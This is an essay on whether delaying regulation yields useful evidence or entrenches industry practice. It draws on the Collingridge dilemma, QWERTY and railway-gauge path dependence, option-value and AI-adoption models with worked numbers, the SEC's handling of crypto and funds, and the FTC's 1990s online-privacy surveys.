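# Does Delaying Regulation Produce Useful Evidence or Lock In Industry Practice?

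## What it means to wait, and the two arguments about it

Regulatory delay is any choice to leave a practice without binding rules for a time. Governments have chosen it for internet platforms, medical tests, financial derivatives and, in the 2020s, artificial intelligence. Its defenders say nobody understands a new technology well enough to write good rules, and a few years of use will supply the missing evidence. Its critics reply that those years let an industry grow until changing it would be too disruptive for any government.

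David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, combined the two arguments in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early on, a government could easily change a technology's course but knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. Later it knows about the harm, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Writers on regulation now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

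Collingridge's argument is mostly about remedies for the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest. Collingridge reasoned that if nobody can foresee the mistakes, decision-makers should choose options whose mistakes are cheap to repair. He called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its "control cost", and he expected it to be high for technologies with long lead times, large units and a lot of specialised infrastructure. We can apply the same measure to a rule by asking how much it would cost to repair if it turned out to be wrong.

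### Four ways to wait

Delay comes in four forms, and they differ a good deal in how much anyone learns from them.

The simplest way to wait is to pass no law. Britain convened international summits on AI and set up the world's first AI Safety Institute without passing a law specific to AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes the "strong temptation to delay" that uncertainty creates. A government in this position can still learn if it pays for its own tests and outsiders can observe the product. But firms don't have to share information with it, so it sees mostly what they choose to publish.

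An agency may instead use enforcement discretion, which means saying that it has a power but declining to use it. According to Robertson's *For Regulators, It's All About Timing* (2023), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the sale of investments, left cryptoassets in a grey area largely outside its system for about 15 years. Such an agency is better placed to learn than one without legal authority, because it can usually open an investigation and demand documents. But *Innovation Inundation*, an essay on the SEC, warns that when an agency holds back, the most aggressive firms may "treat silence as consent".

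A legislature or a president can also forbid an agency or a lower level of government from making rules. President Trump issued an executive order that seeks to override US states' AI rules, as Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser note in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*. A ban probably produces the least evidence of the four. Officials who cannot write a rule have little reason to gather evidence for one, and if the states cannot try different rules, nobody can compare the results.

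Legislators can also pass a law and then postpone its start date. In 2026 the European Union delayed the AI Act's duties on standalone systems it classes as high-risk by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI took effect on schedule in August 2026. Firms that prepare for a published law find out what compliance would cost them and can tell the legislature, but nobody can find out whether the duties reduce harm until somebody has to obey them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" without fixing that.

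### The case for waiting

The argument for patience starts from the risk of acting on a wrong guess. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recall that when steam trains were new, authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the pressure vessels that exploded. A safety rule based on that worry would have limited speed and left the pressure vessels unregulated. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser tell the story to urge humility, though, and they reject simply waiting. Supporters of patience also argue that society loses little by waiting in the early years. Robertson (2023), in *Timing the Regulatory Tightrope*, points out that the market for a new product is generally small, so the benefits of regulating it may be small too. Economists formalize the argument as the option value of waiting, the expected gain from postponing a hard-to-reverse decision until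 people know more. Dickinson and Frazier have made a case for patience with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

Waiting is useful only if evidence appears and reaches the regulator while the evidence is still current and the regulator can still act.

Some of the evidence that regulators wait for comes from lab learning, meaning tests and research that do not need wide use. The rest comes from learning by doing, where harm shows up only once people use the technology. Learning by doing works well for harms that are frequent, quick and visible, but badly for rare disasters. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety regulation, uses the example of nuclear reactors and aircraft. Most of the people and even most of the institutions that run such systems will never experience a severe failure, so they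 learn little from years without one about how likely one is. The article also argues that waiting may be unnecessary, because an entirely new factory process may still emit pollutants that chemists have understood for decades.

Existing evidence may also never leave the firm. The Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki observes that in the early stages, sometimes only the people who develop a technology know its likely consequences. Experts outside the firm are an imperfect substitute. Genus and Stirling mention what Collingridge called the "Kehoe" problem, after the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to an erroneous threshold for safe exposure. A government can obtain some of this evidence through an information duty, a rule that makes firms report, test or open their records without restricting what they may sell. It can impose such a duty even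 while it postpones restrictions.

Evidence can also be out of date by the time a regulator acts on it. Legal scholars speak of a "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. *Innovation Inundation* gives the example of the SEC, which needs 18 to 24 months to draft a conscientious rule, put it out for comment and adopt it. In 2017 alone, initial coin offerings, in which promoters sell newly created digital tokens to the public, raised $5.6 billion. A rule based on what the SEC learned from them would have arrived years late, after promoters had moved on to other products.

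Even if the evidence exists, is up to date and has reached the right people, the regulator must still be able to use it. Critics of delay have the most to say on this point.

### How a practice locks in

Lock-in occurs when a practice stays in place because changing it has become difficult or expensive, even if people know of a better one. It has several causes, and some wear off much faster than others.

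A firm that has already paid for its equipment will keep using an inferior process as long as running it costs less than buying and running the replacement. When the equipment wears out, the firm is free to choose again. Users also face switching costs, because of the skills they have learned and the data they have stored, and these costs can last as long as the users do.

Network effects arise when a product becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it, and they can preserve a choice long after the people who made it have died. Railway gauge is an example. The engineer George Stephenson brought a gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches from a coal tramway near Newcastle to the early public railways. None of the original equipment is still in use, yet over half of the world's track has that gauge. Puffert (2008), in *Path Dependence*, explains that each new set of wheels has to fit the existing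 track and each new line has to connect to neighbouring lines. Spain chose a different gauge and has kept it; conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

Contracts add a legal obstacle to changing an industry practice. While the practice is lawful, firms take out loans and customers build businesses on a supplier's product, so a later rule upsets bargains that people made in good faith. Lobbying adds political resistance, since firms have more money for it as their revenue grows. This legal and political side of lock-in is usually called entrenchment, meaning that firms, users and investors who rely on a practice resist changing it.

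A regulator should treat these obstacles differently. If a rule would force millions of users to relearn their work, the regulator should count that loss when assessing the rule. But a lobbying campaign may succeed even if the rule would cause the public no loss.

### Path dependence and the objection to it

Economists study lock-in as part of path dependence, the way early choices shape which later choices are affordable or politically possible. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rival machines were coming to market, some with more sensible layouts. Touch typing arrived late in the decade, and its teachers adapted it to QWERTY from the start. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave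 new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. Retraining typists was expensive, while changing the keys on a machine was getting cheaper, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, supplied a model. People arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. Both improve as more people adopt them, and B improves faster. These are the payoffs to the next adopter in one version, which Puffert reprints:

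| Earlier adoptions of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 31 |

The first person chooses A because it is worth 10 and B is worth 4. After fifty people have done the same, A is worth 15 to the next person, while B is still worth 4 because nobody has adopted it. So B never gets started, although it would have been worth 19 after fifty adoptions. The table also shows that delay makes intervening more expensive. A subsidy of a little over 6 would have persuaded the first person to choose B, but after fifty adoptions of A it would take more than 11. Arthur concluded that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily change such an outcome.

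Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that this hardly ever happens in practice. They complain that the term "path dependence" covers very different situations. An early choice may persist and do no harm, like the side on which a person parts their hair. It may turn out badly although nobody could have known better at the time. They see a market failure only when a better alternative was known and feasible and people still failed to take it. They call this "third-degree" path dependence and think it needs very restrictive assumptions, because if B is worth so much more, its owner can subsidise the early users and earn the money back later.

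Liebowitz and Margolis's test case is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years, but that early lead did not lock buyers in. VHS outsold it within months of going on sale there because VHS cassettes held longer recordings. Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed David's account of the keyboard. He had relied on US Navy experiments in which the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days, and they showed that the experiments were dubious. The ergonomic studies they prefer give Dvorak an advantage of 2 to 6 percent, though Puffert cites an ergonomics expert who puts it at about 10 percent. Hossain and Morgan later looked for lock-in using laboratory markets and found no case of people staying with an inferior product, as Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts.

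This criticism of QWERTY as a story of market failure is hard to rebut, but it applies less to regulation than it may seem to. Governments wait because nobody yet knows the harm, and Liebowitz and Margolis agree that when people could not have known better, the outcome can be regrettable and costly to change. Their remedy also depends on somebody profiting from the switch. If a product harms people who neither buy nor sell it, the owner of a safer one may earn nothing by sparing them. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) also limit their claim to private markets, where they find no empirical support for inferior lock-in, and add that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

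The record of past regulation is better evidence against the most pessimistic view of delay. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety rules and finds that control tends to arrive late and then catch up. Industrial countries, for example, had millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Advocates of regulation often lost at first, but the industry's growth then helped them because it made the damage more visible. The article counts this as success only where the damage is not sudden or irreversible. On that record, waiting makes control harder, sometimes much harder, but only occasionally impossible.

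### Laws lock in too

A rule can become as hard to change as an industry practice, so none of this favours early rules as such. Britain's railways hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons until after the Second World War. Puffert reports an estimate by the historian Peter Scott that modern wagons, with the infrastructure to match, would have saved about 56 percent of the railways' operating costs. Collieries and other private owners held many of the old wagons, and nineteenth-century regulation protected them by making the railways either carry the wagons at set rates or pay heavy compensation. The rules made sense when officials wrote them but stayed in force for decades after the reasons for them had gone. The wagons went out of use only after the state had nationalised both the railways and the mines.

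David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, gives a general explanation of why institutions persist. They let people coordinate because everyone expects everyone else to follow them, and an organisation's codes and channels of information resemble durable machinery. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser add that officials are reluctant to reopen a rule because political agreement on it is hard to win. A legislature can include a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, but firms that have come to like the law will lobby for renewal.

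### Three products at one agency

Robertson's account of the SEC sets both arguments side by side, in one field of law and with real products.

Cryptoassets grew from nothing into a trillion-dollar market while their legal status was unclear. When the SEC finally took action against the industry, the industry's defenders said that strict enforcement was unfair after so long. Robertson thinks the agency has the better legal argument, but that the delay helps the industry anyway. The first crypto exchanges would have found it much harder to object if the SEC had pursued them when they emerged.

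The SEC did not bring crypto under a rule early, but it did write one for money market funds, and the result was hardly better. These funds, which date from the 1970s, are legally mutual funds but work much like bank accounts. Some commentators saw well before 2008 that investors might all rush to withdraw at once. Such rushes occurred in September 2008 and again in March 2020, and after the first, a multi-trillion-dollar industry still defeated strict reform. The SEC had current evidence of the danger but lacked the strength to act on most of it. It has since adopted further changes, but its proposal for "swing pricing", which would charge departing investors for the costs their withdrawals impose, met "significant industry pushback" (Watson 2026).

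By contrast, exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade throughout the day like a company's, support the case for waiting. The SEC began to allow them in the early 1990s through individual exemption letters and adopted a general rule only in 2019. By 2025 they held over $12 trillion, and Robertson sees little social downside in the plain ones. Banning them at the start would have been a mistake. The SEC also watched closely while it waited, since each fund had to apply and the agency could review it before it opened.

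Robertson concludes only that "regulatory options diminish as the size of the market grows", and does not propose a rule for the right moment to regulate. The evidence covers three products at a single agency, which is hardly enough to support a stronger conclusion.

### Four questions for every case

Histories like these are easy to bend. A critic of delay can begin the story at the crisis, a defender at the invention, and both tend to forget that rules produce evidence as well, by forcing firms to keep records or by letting researchers compare what happened before and after. Asking the same four questions of platforms, biotechnology, derivatives and frontier AI makes the bending harder:

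1. What evidence appeared while there was no rule?
2. Could government still act on that evidence?
3. What evidence did a rule produce?
4. Could government undo a rule that turned out to be mistaken?

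## When waiting pays: the economic models

The standard economic account of waiting comes from Arrow and Fisher's (1974) *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which considers an authority deciding whether to allow development of a natural area. The area can't be restored afterwards, and nobody yet knows how much it will be worth intact. Arrow and Fisher found that the prospect of learning more is itself a reason to wait, and that its value can be calculated. They called this value quasi-option value, which most economists now shorten to option value.

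In an invented example, a project on the land would earn 1 in the first period. In the second period it is equally likely to be worth 6 or −4, where −4 means that the environmental damage outweighs the income. Building now is therefore worth 1 plus the average of 6 and −4, which comes to 2. An official who expects to learn nothing more before the second period values waiting at 1, the average value of building later, and so builds now. An official who expects to learn the project's second-period value before that period begins can wait and build only if the value is 6. Waiting is then worth half of 6, or 3, which is more than building now. The option value is 2, the difference between waiting with this information (3) and waiting without it (1).

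Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves that this difference is never negative and shows that it is formally equivalent to the option value of a firm that can postpone building a factory until it knows the price of its product.

Option value corrects a bias in the calculation, but a positive option value doesn't mean that waiting is right. If the project earned 3 in the first period, building now would be worth 4 and would beat waiting, even though the option value would still be 2. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) defended the idea against a critic who had confused a positive option value with a reason to wait.

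Applying option value to regulation requires deciding which step is irreversible. The OECD notes that both the costs of a policy and the damage it is meant to prevent can be irreversible. Option value is an argument for delaying steps that are hard to reverse. It supports delaying a law that would be hard to undo, but it also supports holding back a product whose spread would be hard to undo, which usually takes an early rule. People who cite option value in favour of regulatory delay have often assumed that the law is hard to reverse without checking whether the product's spread is.

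### The law as the irreversible step

Parisi, Fon and Ghei took the second view in a 2004 model that treats lawmaking as an investment. A legislature spends time and money on a law and cannot recover them if the law turns out to be useless, much as a firm cannot recover the cost of a specialised factory. Fagan and Khan write in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules* that lawmakers in this model delay more if the lawmaking costs are sunk, if the legal environment is becoming more certain, if the rule will be worth more later than now, and if its immediate benefits are small.

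Those conditions fit a small market whose effects are becoming clearer every year. They are a poor match where the harm is already large, because a rule would then bring large immediate benefits.

Parisi, Fon and Ghei also extend the model to cases in which a legislature learns from enacting a law. Some evidence cannot exist until somebody has to obey the rule, as with the postponed duties in the EU's AI Act, so a legislature cannot get it by waiting. The extension weakens the case for delay, though a bad law still does some harm while the legislature learns from it.

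According to *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (2009), lawmakers in a fast-moving field gain information by delaying, but they should delay less when the law is less precise. This is probably because a broad standard leaves agencies and courts to settle the details later, so the legislature has less to get wrong when it votes.

In Fagan and Khan's own model, a crisis may arrive at any time, and private citizens can take precautions that make a future rule work better. Delay has a further drawback in this model, because citizens take fewer precautions if the rule is a long way off. Fagan and Khan conclude that lawmakers should act earlier than they would if citizens' behaviour were fixed, although a law against a crisis that never comes is a waste of effort.

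### Whether learning needs real use

In the models so far, information arrives whatever the decision-maker does. Fisher and Hanemann pointed out that this is a strong assumption, and separated two cases. "Independent" learning is much like lab learning, since biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without anyone clearing the forest. "Dependent" learning is learning by doing, as when an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, and it strengthens the case for some development. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was more common when the uncertainty was about environmental damage, but said this was an empirical question.

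Forty years later, economists are having the same disagreement about AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman assume independent learning and recommend slow adoption. Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto assumes dependent learning and mostly recommends fast adoption.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at some random date, and if it does, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Before each switch, a planner compares the extra output from the new technology with the expected loss, which depends on the probability of a disaster, its likely timing, the chance that the sector will be unable to switch back, and the damage it would then suffer. As years pass without a disaster, the planner considers one less likely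 ("no news is good news") and lets more dangerous sectors switch.

In their worked example, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to abandon it. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. Adoption should be this slow because when disasters take decades to appear, each year without one is only weak evidence of safety. By their updating formula, 20 years without a disaster reduce its probability only from 20 percent to about 8 percent.

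Acemoglu and Lensman find that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, but only if the potential damage is large. They give two reasons. First, they assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster progress also means a worse disaster. Second, when a technology grows quickly, most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little of the total. In sectors where the technology would be worth having even after a disaster, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

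In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax tailored to each sector would correct this. If governments cannot design one, temporarily banning the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm can still help.

Acemoglu and Lensman say there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the inputs, so the figures of 40 and 60 years are not reliable forecasts. The more important weakness is that the planner in their model learns just as fast if nobody uses the technology. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread, and they leave experiments with early adoption to future work.

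### Gans's model, worked through

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces that assumption. In the first of two periods, a planner chooses what share of possible uses will adopt AI. If AI is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out before the second period equals that share, so with no adoption the planner learns nothing.

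Suppose AI is harmful with probability p. Adopting it brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 4. The planner gives the second period 0.9 times the weight of the first.

Without any learning, full adoption is worth 1 − 4p in each period. That is positive if p is below 0.25.

Now let the planner learn by doing and reverse course freely. Full adoption is again worth 1 − 4p in the first period. In the second, the planner withdraws the technology if it proved harmful and otherwise keeps it, with a benefit of 1. The total is

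(1 − 4p) + 0.9(1 − p) = 1.9 − 4.9p,

which is positive if p is below about 0.39. Take a planner who puts the probability at 0.3. This planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but to gain 0.63 in the second, and should adopt at once. In effect the first period is a paid experiment.

If adoption is irreversible, the experiment costs more. Let x be the share that adopts in the first period. If no harm comes to light, everyone else adopts in the second. If harm does come to light, the first adopters are stuck but the planner can spare the rest. The total value is

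(x + 0.9)(1 − 4p) + 2.7p × x(1 − x).

The first part is what the planner would expect from the same schedule without learning. The second part is the value of learning. The planner discovers harm with probability px and then spares the remaining share, 1 − x, a net loss of 3, or 2.7 after discounting. This part is zero if nobody adopts, because the planner learns nothing, and zero if everybody adopts, because the discovery comes too late to spare anyone the loss.

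Full adoption is best only if the value is still rising when x reaches 1. The slope there is 1 − 6.7p, so p must be below about 0.15. Between about 0.15 and 0.29, the planner should adopt partially. The best share is about 69 percent at p = 0.2 and half at p = 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.29, the only reason to adopt at all is to learn, and above that range the planner does better by never starting.

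Gans compares learning by doing with lab learning. The table assumes a lab that is certain to find any harm by the second period.

| How the planner learns | Adoption in the first period if it is reversible | Adoption in the first period if it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | Full if p is below 0.25, otherwise none | Full if p is below 0.25, otherwise none |
| Lab learning | Full if p is below 0.25, otherwise none | Full if p is below 0.15, otherwise none |
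| Learning by doing | Full if p is below 0.39, otherwise none | Full if p is below 0.15, partial up to 0.29, otherwise none |

At p = 0.2 and with irreversible adoption, a planner with a good laboratory should hold everything back for one period, while a planner without one should let about two thirds of users go ahead, even though the technology and the danger are the same. Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mostly about a factual question, where evidence of harm comes from, and the answer probably differs from one harm to another. A laboratory can test whether a model gives useful help with a cyberattack, but it is much less able to show what happens to schooling after every pupil has had a chatbot for ten years because, as Gans notes, laboratories may miss how people adapt.

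These thresholds follow from the value functions. Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign where there should be a plus in the reversible threshold, which would make it 0.61 instead of 0.39. The draft's upper limit for partial adoption comes to 0.33, but a planner at that point would do better not to adopt at all. These errors don't change the direction of the argument. The published version, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans 2025), also concludes that learning by doing generally favours acceleration, and more strongly if adoption is reversible.

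In his opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans expects some of AI's consequences to be hard to reverse and proposes small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

### The price of turning back, and the size of the trial

Most real decisions fall between Gans's two extremes because a government can reverse them, but at a cost. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) models a regulator who learns an activity's effects only after approving it, and can then undo it at a cost. In this model, the regulator should block the activity at the outset only if it is harmful on average and the cost of undoing it is above a certain level.

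Suppose an activity is equally likely to be worth 1 or −2 per period, and the second period counts three times as much as the first. On average the activity does harm. But if the regulator allows it and then undoes it in the bad case, the expected value is −0.5 in the first period plus 1.5 in the second, minus half the cost of undoing it. If undoing it costs less than 2, the regulator should therefore approve the activity despite the average harm, because the first period shows whether to continue.

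Firms can see this too. In the same example, leaving a harmful activity in place costs 6 in the second period, so the regulator will let it stand once undoing it costs more than 6. If a firm wins approval when undoing the activity would cost 1, then rebuilds its business so that undoing it would cost 7, a trial worth 0.5 becomes an expected loss of 2. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that the threat of later regulation can give firms a reason to do this. The regulator's patience encourages this entrenchment, which makes a policy of "approve now and review later" less attractive than it looks on the day of approval.

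A firm may also drop a project that would probably have been good for everyone because it fears that the regulator will later undo it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren therefore identify cases in which a regulator does better by promising not to revisit its decision.

A smaller trial is easier to reverse, but its usefulness also depends on how much can be learned from it. Fisher and Hanemann had already recognized that the case for early development depends on how quickly information accumulates with scale. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) builds this into a model of AI testing. To get the chance of learning something, the model divides the number of test users by the number that would make learning certain, then raises the result to a power below 1. If the power is 0.5, a trial with 1 percent of the users needed for certainty has a 10 percent chance of producing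 information. If the power is 0.1, the same trial has a 63 percent chance, so a mass release isn't necessary for learning about the technology.

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers expect less harm than the rest of society does, and that a regulator cannot observe how much harm a developer expects. Under these assumptions taxes fail, because the regulator doesn't know what tax would change a particular developer's decision. In their two-stage solution, the regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a test on a limited group of users, then uses the test results to permit wider release or order withdrawal. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary version of the first stage.

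### Counting both mistakes

The models above are mainly about how fast a technology should spread. A legislature choosing when to regulate has to weigh the mistake of leaving a harmful practice alone against the mistake of restricting a harmless one. The following model compares the two. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

A practice is harmful with probability p, in which case it costs society H per period until a rule stops it. If the practice is harmless, a rule costs C per period for nothing. There is a short early period and a later one, which has weight D because it lasts longer. Four more probabilities match the four questions that the cases in the following sections have to answer:

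- q is the chance that waiting reveals the harm.
- r is the chance that government can still act on it.
- q′ is the chance that people discover that a rule is needless.
- s is the chance that government then repeals it.

A government that waits bears the harm throughout the early period, and throughout the later one unless it both learns of the harm and can act, which happens with probability qr. Its expected loss is

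pH[1 + D(1 − qr)].

A government that acts now loses only if the practice was harmless. It bears the cost of the needless rule throughout the early period, and throughout the later one unless somebody discovers the mistake and the legislature repeals the rule. Its expected loss is

(1 − p)C[1 + D(1 − q′s)].

Let p = 0.2, H = 4, C = 1 and D = 3. Then pH and (1 − p)C are both 0.8, so the stakes are equal and waiting is better exactly when qr is greater than q′s. In this case, the government should wait if it is more likely to correct a harmful omission than a needless rule.

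| Situation | q | r | q′ | s | Loss from waiting | Loss from acting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence arrives and government can use it | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.47 | 2.84 |
| Little evidence, entrenched industry | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.82 | 2.84 |
| The same, but the rule has a sunset clause | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.82 | 2.12 |
| Little evidence at first, but an information duty during the wait | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.43 | 2.84 |

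The first row describes the situation that defenders of waiting have in mind, and with those numbers waiting is better by a wide margin. The harm doesn't have to be unlikely for waiting to be better, as long as p stays below about 0.33.

In the second row, the evidence is poor and the industry has become hard to change. Waiting has almost no advantage left, but it is still no worse than acting, because a needless rule would be equally hard to remove. Critics of delay tend to overlook that industry lock-in justifies an early rule only if the rule is easier to change than the industry is.

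If a sunset clause raises s from 0.3 to 0.9, the expected loss from acting now falls to 2.12, which makes acting now clearly better than waiting. An s of 0.9 is optimistic, given the likely lobbying for renewal. With these numbers, acting now would be better at any s above 0.32, though the margin would be tiny just above that value.

In the last row, the government waits but requires firms to report or test in the meantime. If this requirement doubles q from 0.4 to 0.8, the expected loss from waiting falls by 0.38. The requirement is therefore worth at most 0.38, and its total cost to firms and the government should not exceed that. It would be worth nothing if the alternative were a rule with a sunset clause, which has an expected loss of 2.12, because waiting would still not be the better choice.

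The model multiplies information, q, by the ability to act on it, r. The same duty would be worth 0.86 if r were 0.9 and nothing if r were zero, however alarming the reports. A government that commissions research while losing its legal authority or political support raises q but loses the benefit as r falls.

### Rules as experiments

A provisional rule can raise both q′ and s. Spitzer and Talley (2014), in *On Experimentation and Real Options in Financial Regulation*, study US financial agencies, which must convince courts that they have weighed the costs and benefits of a new rule. An agency might adopt a rule for a trial period and go back to the old arrangement if the rule fails. The information from the trial is a real benefit, but judges have been sceptical of it and have arguably discouraged agencies from counting it.

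Spitzer and Talley find no principled reason to leave such benefits out. But in their model, regulators are plausibly too eager to experiment and judges too reluctant. That seems sensible, because an agency that can call any rule an experiment can easily avoid justifying it.

A trial also has to be able to produce useful evidence. If a provisional rule bans a product everywhere, nobody can observe the product's effects, and the agency learns only what the ban cost. A rule that applies only in some places or to some firms leaves a comparison group. In the model, the rule's design determines q′, so adding a sunset clause to a badly designed rule raises s but gives legislators no better basis for choosing between renewal and repeal.

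### Why competing firms may tell the regulator less

The industry is often the quickest source of evidence, but Callander and Li (2024) argue in *Regulating an Innovative Industry* that a regulator may learn less from ten firms than from one.

In their model, a regulator must decide whether to approve an innovation. Only the firms know how good the resulting products would be. One firm, the incumbent, dominates the existing market. If the regulator approves the innovation, the firm with the best new product takes the whole market. The firms can recommend a decision but cannot prove anything.

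The entrants earn nothing today, so any entrant that would win the new market recommends approval, whether or not the innovation is good for society. The regulator therefore learns little from entrants' recommendations. The incumbent's recommendation is informative because it already has profits to lose and recommends approval only if the new product is better than the existing one. But it also withholds its recommendation from a good innovation if a rival would win the market with it. When all firms are equally likely to have the best product, the incumbent has a one-in-two chance of winning against one entrant and a one-in-ten chance against nine. With more competitors, the incumbent, whose recommendation is the only credible one, recommends approval less often, so the regulator approves less often. If the regulator cares mainly about avoiding harm, the probability of approval falls towards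 zero as the number of firms grows.

Callander and Li see this pattern in the history of FM radio. RCA, which dominated American radio in the 1930s, told the Federal Communications Commission that FM would interfere with existing AM stations and with television. The commission cited these fears when it restricted FM, and listeners waited more than a decade for the better technology.

The model starts from a ban that the regulator can lift, so poor information leads to too little innovation. Where firms may sell a product until somebody objects, as with most software, an uninformed regulator who does nothing leaves the product on sale, so the loss of information would tend to favour the industry. Callander and Li also exclude cases in which firms can supply hard evidence or run small experiments. This is a good reason for an information duty to require test results and records as well as the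 firms' opinions, because competition makes the opinions less useful.

### Catastrophe and concealment

The most serious omission from these models is catastrophic harm. In the illustration above, even a government that always learns of the harm and can always act must bear it for one period. That loss is 0.8 when H = 4 and 8 when H = 40. Acting now can never lose more than 3.2, so when H = 40 no amount of learning would make waiting worthwhile. Learning by doing gives no warning if the first sign of harm is the catastrophe itself. Gans's model has the same limit, because its planner always survives the first period and can use what it learned. Acemoglu and Lensman include a disaster, but they treat society as risk-neutral, meaning that it weighs a one percent chance of losing 100 the same as a certain loss of 1. They acknowledge that risk aversion could change the balance considerably.

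The two-period models also treat the length of the wait as fixed. In practice, q usually rises with time while r falls, which is the Collingridge dilemma. A legislature has to choose when to act without knowing how either will change.

The other large omission is deliberate concealment. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner and Gans's planner both treat silence as good news, which is reasonable only if somebody would have reported bad news. Suppose a planner thinks a product has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, and that a period of full use would reveal any harm to its maker. If the maker always reports what it finds, silence lowers the probability to zero. If the maker hides evidence of harm half the time, silence should lower it only to 11 percent, and if the maker hides it nine times in ten, only to 18 percent.

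## Online privacy and Facebook's acquisitions: two US decisions to wait

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects American consumers and shares enforcement of competition law with the Justice Department. In the late 1990s it advised Congress to leave online privacy to the industry for the time being, and measured websites' practices in the meantime. In 2012 it let Facebook buy Instagram but reserved the right to revisit the deal. The delay on privacy produced good evidence within about three years, but Congress did not act on it. The FTC took its evidence on Instagram to court eight years after the purchase, and the market had changed by the time a judge ruled.

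### The 1997 Framework

On 1 July 1997 the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which 18 federal agencies produced under the presidential adviser Ira Magaziner. Magaziner described it as a commitment by government not to act, according to the Washington law firm Wiley, Rein & Fielding (1997). In an accompanying directive, President Clinton told every agency head to let the private sector lead (*Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997).

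The administration's main reason for waiting was the pacing problem. Business models were changing so fast that rules would probably be "outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". On privacy, the White House preferred self-regulation but said it would re-evaluate if that failed. This made the delay conditional, at least on paper, but the administration set no date for the review and didn't say how it would measure failure.

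The Framework recognized the risk of lock-in with internet tariffs. It called for a quick worldwide agreement against them, "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs", but did not apply the same reasoning to firms that might come to depend on collecting personal data.

### What the FTC's surveys measured

In March 1998, 40 FTC staff spent two weeks visiting over 1,400 websites. They recorded whether each site collected personal information and whether it told visitors anything about how it used that information. *Privacy Online* (Landesberg, Levin and colleagues, 1998) reported that 92 percent of a general sample of commercial sites collected personal information and only 14 percent disclosed anything about their practices. Of 212 children's sites, 89 percent collected information from children, and fewer than 10 percent gave parents any control over it.

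According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), its commissioners voted 5–0 to release the report. They asked Congress for a law to protect children, and Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act that October, so legislators could still act quickly on evidence when the subject was narrow and the victims were sympathetic. For adults, the FTC gave self-regulation more time, and a majority of commissioners did so again in 1999.

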